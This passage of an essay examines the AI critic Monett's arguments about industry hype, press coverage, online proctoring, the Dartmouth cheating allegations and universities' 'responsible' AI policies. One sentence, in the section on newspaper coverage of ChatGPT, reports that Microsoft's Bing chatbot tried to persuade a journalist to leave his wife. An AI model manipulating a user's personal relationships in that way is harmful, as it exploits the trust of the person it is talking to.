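Critics of the letter can fairly object that someone with a stake in a claim may still be right about it. Signatories who dismissed the executives' forecasts as marketing explained why the executives might exaggerate but did not show that they had. Executives also see unreleased models and internal test results, so they may know things that independent scientists do not. On hard reasoning problems, the executives' optimism has proved more accurate than the signatories' doubts.

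Some people who expect very powerful AI do not sell it. Combs notes that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed a petition in October 2025 to prohibit developing superintelligence. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers.

The executives' later behaviour further complicates the letter's account. In July 2026 employees of AI companies petitioned the US government to help slow the industry down, according to Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026). Amodei later delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, as he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A company interested only in sales would have little reason to postpone its next model.

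A sceptic can answer that warnings are also advertising, because a product that frightens its own makers sounds powerful. The ICCL and similar groups have accused technology executives of using fear to draw governments into an AI race. The delay was also small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The sceptic's argument is stronger against executives than against their employees, who gain less from publicity and could lose income if the industry slowed.

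Even if all three executives were sincere and knew more than anyone outside their companies, von der Leyen's staff could not have told from the executives' words alone whether they were hearing knowledge or salesmanship. They needed evidence that outsiders could check, such as a test run by an organisation with nothing to sell. This is a good reason to accept the letter's request for impartial evidence but reject its confidence that the forecast was wrong.

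Von der Leyen has since adopted some of the industry's language of caution. Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* that in September 2026 she called for Europe to "pace the frontier", while US officials and some technology executives argued that slowing down could help China. The Commission plans to bring the main AI laboratories together to discuss how Europe can support their efforts, according to *State of the Union 2026* (European Commission, 2026). It will therefore be listening to some of the same companies again. It also plans to keep working with partner countries to evaluate models and verify claims about them, which is much closer to what the signatories wanted.

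## Her talks and posts on press coverage and AI in education

Monett has objected to press coverage and to AI in education mostly in talks and papers, which are easier to consult than her posts. She raised many of these objections in her October 2022 keynote in Strasbourg, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In that keynote, Monett quoted Andreas Schleicher, who directs education work at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Schleicher had written that AI and sensors could adapt lessons to each student and show teachers "where students get interested and where they get bored". He had also written that AI was helping exams "make big leaps", for instance by scoring essays. Monett replied that the promise of AI in education sometimes looks very different from the reality.

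She began with Britain's school-leaving exams, which the government cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic. England's exam regulator asked teachers to rank their pupils and estimate their grades, then used a formula to fit the grades to each school's past results. The formula lowered nearly 40% of the teachers' estimates. A strong pupil at a school with poor past results could lose a university place because of how earlier pupils had done. After protests, the government went back to the teachers' estimates within days.

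The exam formula did real harm, but it used ordinary statistics, not machine learning. In *On machine unintelligence and ethical principles*, Monett (2026) has since insisted that a system can use data and statistics without being AI. She criticises the education writer Stephen Downes for treating the last century's mechanical teaching machines as forerunners of AI. By her standard, the formula was a poor example of AI in education.

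Her other main example was online proctoring, in which software monitors students through their webcams during an exam and flags behaviour it classes as suspicious. She called it inaccurate and said nobody had compared it extensively with human experience. She objected that students could not opt out and that companies used and shared their data without consent. She also blamed schools and universities for "buying what they are told".

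These cases count against Schleicher's "big leaps" in assessment. They are not evidence against the hope that software can adapt lessons to each student, because both concern exams.

### The cheating allegations at Dartmouth

In April 2021 the Boston Globe reported on cheating allegations at Dartmouth College's medical school. Monett showed the report in her keynote with the note "Administration, faculty!" and called it a "typical case of anthropomorphism, a window to lack of accountability".

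The school had accused 17 students based on activity logs from Canvas, the online platform that held their course materials. The logs showed students' devices requesting course pages during exams, and the school took this as a sign that the students were looking up answers. But a phone or laptop that is still signed in can refresh a Canvas page when nobody is using it, and the log records that request too.

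Somebody at the school had to decide that a page request meant a student was reading, that the student was reading to cheat, and that a log was enough evidence to punish anyone. A reporter who writes that "the software caught the students" leaves out these decisions and the people who made them. Monett's note is so short that it could be a correction to the newspaper or a rebuke to the school, but either way she names the people who had to answer for the accusations.

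The school dropped the charges in June 2021. Monett's next slide, captioned "A couple of months later...", links to an article by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. According to its headline, Dartmouth ended a "misguided investigation" after students and rights groups spoke out.

The outcome supports her point about accountability, because the charges collapsed after outsiders asked how the school had read its logs. It is less relevant to AI, since a list of page requests is not AI. Whatever its wording, the press coverage helped the students by making the case public.

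Monett objects to many other verbs, and some of them do much less damage. In her 2026 commentary, she denies that current AI can review, summarise, translate or compose, partly because human reviewers do not work by multiplying matrices. But anyone who knows both languages can check a translation, whatever process produced it. A journalist who writes that a program caught a cheat also hides who made the accusation, and there is no such decision to hide when a program translates a letter.

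### How newspapers covered ChatGPT

Monett's complaint that the press repeats companies' claims has some support from studies of news coverage. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, analysed 760 articles from six British news outlets and found that nearly 60% were about the industry's products, announcements or initiatives. Such articles can still be critical, so the figure is stronger evidence that the industry influenced what the press covered than that the press accepted its claims.

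In *Ask Me Anything* (2026), Jascha Bareis of the University of Fribourg looked for recurring metaphors, stories and appeals to emotion in what was written after ChatGPT's launch. The study covers the websites of six chatbots (including older versions saved by the Internet Archive), public statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles published between November 2022 and August 2024.

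According to Bareis, the hype began when companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge. ChatGPT's page displayed the words "Ask me anything!", although the program could not look anything up at first and often got facts wrong. Journalists then focused on how uncanny the chatbots seemed. Kevin Roose of the Times published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Newspapers also described the companies' rivalry as a battle. In 2023 researchers and executives signed open letters warning of human extinction. Bareis thinks these letters drew attention away from questions such as who owns the models and the data.

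Bareis found that the Times used the language of battle to describe rivalry more than the chief executives did, which does not fit the complaint that journalists merely repeat what companies tell them. Times journalists wrote of an "arms race", while Google's Sundar Pichai told Roose that he sometimes worried when people used the word "race". The newspaper added this hype itself, so checking the companies' claims would not have removed it.

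Bareis chose the 86 articles by hand from more than 800 search results, many of them duplicates or irrelevant, and did not count how many were sensational. The study therefore explains how coverage can contribute to hype but cannot show how much of it did, even in this one newspaper. Bareis also defines hype as exaggerated and implausible, but treats the warnings of extinction as hype without explaining in any detail why they are implausible.

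*Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) describes a similar problem in reporting on education. It analyzed the language used around the launch and found that portraying AI as humanlike supported stories about fear and existential risk. In education, treating a program as if it had intentions also leads people to misjudge students' abilities and how students use the program.

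Bareis advises critics to ignore people who spread hype, or preferably to deny them a platform, because even hostile attention helps them. Critics who do respond should, in Bareis's view, question these people's authority to speak rather than the plausibility of their claims. Monett questions both. The letter to von der Leyen questioned whether executives were suitable sources, but much of Monett's own writing is about what machines cannot do. A newspaper could hardly follow Bareis's advice when the speaker runs a company whose product hundreds of millions of people use, and if it did, false claims would go uncorrected.

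### From a "bright" future to refusal

In 2022 Monett still told her audience that the future of AI in education was "bright", provided people paid careful attention to how, for what and for whom they used it. She urged teachers to start AI literacy early and to have students build things with available tools.

By 2025 she was arguing for refusing AI in education. In *Against the Commodification of Education*, Monett and Paquet (2025) deny that schools and universities have to adopt AI and describe not using it as "an act of resistance". They object that AI companies built their systems from other people's work without permission and have close ties with the institutions that buy from them.

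Monett also co-wrote *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* with 17 others (Guest, Suarez and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares the acceptance of AI companies' claims with academia's earlier acceptance of the tobacco and oil industries' reasoning. It rejects the ideas that universities must "embrace the future" and that students are all cheating or all need AI.

Several of her co-authors had already signed an open letter to Dutch universities that June, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*. In it, Guest, van Rooij and colleagues (2025) asked the universities to ban AI for student assignments, as they ban essay mills, and to reconsider their financial relationships with AI companies. Monett was not among the initial signatories.

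This group's alternative is critical AI literacy, which means knowing how AI works and also asking who profits from it, whom it harms and when not to use it. A student with ordinary AI literacy might know how to get a good essay out of a chatbot, while one with critical AI literacy would also see that the essay was set to train a skill they won't acquire by using the chatbot. Radboud University, where several of the group work, links the idea to conceptual clarity, "slow science" and respect for expertise.

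Replication Index's *Against the “Against”* (2025), a blog post written with ChatGPT's help, objects that Guest and colleagues treat every use of AI as uncritical. It argues that AI can speed up learning and sharpen critical thinking when used properly.

Monett offers an answer to this in her 2026 commentary, though she addressed it to Downes. She writes that the data-hungry kinds of AI are "unethical at their core" and that no benefit excuses the practices behind them. Her objection therefore also applies to careful use, which doesn't change those practices.

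Monett writes that AI products aimed at students and teachers are "predestined to harm", but the study she cites only partly supports her, because the harm depended on how the chatbot was designed. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did better in practice than students without one, but scored 17% worse on a later exam that they all took unaided. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, which largely prevented the loss.

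### Responsible Realism

Some universities acknowledge the harms of AI but still promote it. Monett calls this stance Responsible Realism, a term she developed with Ariel Guersenzvaig of the Elisava design school in Barcelona.

Monett made AI hype the subject of a public lecture at the University of Copenhagen, *Responsible Realism and Critical AI*. She argues that hype creates unrealistic expectations and that the industry presents its technology as inevitable, which together push people to adopt AI even where it is unsuitable. Institutions, she says, then admit the risks, encourage "responsible" use and leave the ethical burden to each user. She adds that "being aware of the harms alone does not reduce them". The university's announcement gives no date for the lecture, but *Critical Perspectives on AI in Higher Education* (2026), from the Norwegian research centre SLATE, lists a talk by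 Monett with the same title in Tromsø on 12 August 2026.

Suppose a university buys access to a chatbot and warns students that it invents references. A student who then hands in an invented reference has broken the rules, but neither the university nor the company that made the chatbot has, so the warning has protected the university more than the student.

Guersenzvaig and Monett (2026, *Resisting Enchantment and Determinism*) examined around forty documents in English, German and Spanish, mostly from European universities, to find out whether universities write this way. They picked out more than thirty passages and found nine recurring patterns, including claims that AI is inevitable and comparisons with human intelligence. Their revised version that March, *When Responsibility Enables Ethics Washing* (2026), concentrated on fewer guidelines. In it they argue that universities can still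 say they acted responsibly simply because they recommended responsible use, while the technology companies are left out.

They chose the passages as illustrations, so this is evidence that the pattern exists, but weak evidence of how common it is. The charge is stronger for some harms than for others. It is reasonable to ask students to check references, but they cannot check how a company paid the people who labelled its data, or renegotiate the university's contract. A university that mentions labour conditions in its guidelines and then tells students to be responsible is giving them a duty they cannot carry out.

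A university's refusal may make no noticeable difference to a company with hundreds of millions of users, but that is a poor reason to pass the responsibility to students, whose individual refusals would have even less effect.

Teachers could take on some of this responsibility without a general ban. The European University Association's *Is your university's responsible AI policy undermining your students' learning* points out that lecturers already have the knowledge needed to use AI well, while students are still acquiring it. It recommends that teachers specify which parts of a task students must do themselves and explain why. This addresses AI's effect on learning but not Monett's objections to the companies.

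### Whether hype is the right target

Some critics who are just as hostile to AI companies think that attacks on hype miss the point. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer accept that there is plenty of hype and that false claims need correcting. But they argue that calling something hype is making a technical claim, that a product cannot do what its seller says, and that nearly all the problems would remain if the hype vanished.

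Blix and Glimmer's clearest example is wages. An employer can pay translators less if a cheaper and somewhat worse program is available and the translators know it. Blix and Glimmer compare this to fast fashion and IKEA furniture, which took over much of the market by being cheap. A company's announcement that AI will soon replace workers serves as both an advertisement to investors and a threat to workers.

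They make a similar argument about surveillance. The US State Department has used AI to search social media for foreign students whose visas it could cancel. The program is bound to flag some of the wrong people. But if the aim is to frighten students into silence, these errors help, because nobody can tell who will be next.

The argument fits some of Monett's cases better than others. At Dartmouth, a false belief about what the logs showed caused the harm, and correcting it ended the case. Online proctoring would still involve filming students in their bedrooms even if the software were perfect. Even with wages, exaggeration matters more than Blix and Glimmer allow, because a threat of replacement weakens once workers can show that the program's work is too poor for any client to accept.

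Much of Monett's work already addresses the objection. In 2022 she devoted a slide to "Surveillance. Control. Power" and quoted the scholar Kate Crawford on underpaid workers, and the 2024 paper listed cheap labour among the causes of the AI boom. Her 2026 commentary defends the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s and who also inspire Blix and Glimmer. She writes there that what matters is "who and what they do to us" with AI.

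Her claim about jobs is more open to criticism. Another 2022 slide read "Jobs are not disappearing. Not yet" and cited a study she had co-written of 9,680 job adverts from a mailing list for robotics researchers. Adverts for robotics jobs are little help in judging what will happen to translators or shop workers, and a count of jobs does not show what they pay.

Downes had weighed AI's energy use against the resources needed to support 600,000 translators. Monett objected that this treated the translators' work and livelihoods as if they had no value, and added that machine translation remains far behind human translators in nuance and cultural sense. That second point would not protect the translators' pay if enough clients accepted a worse translation for less money.
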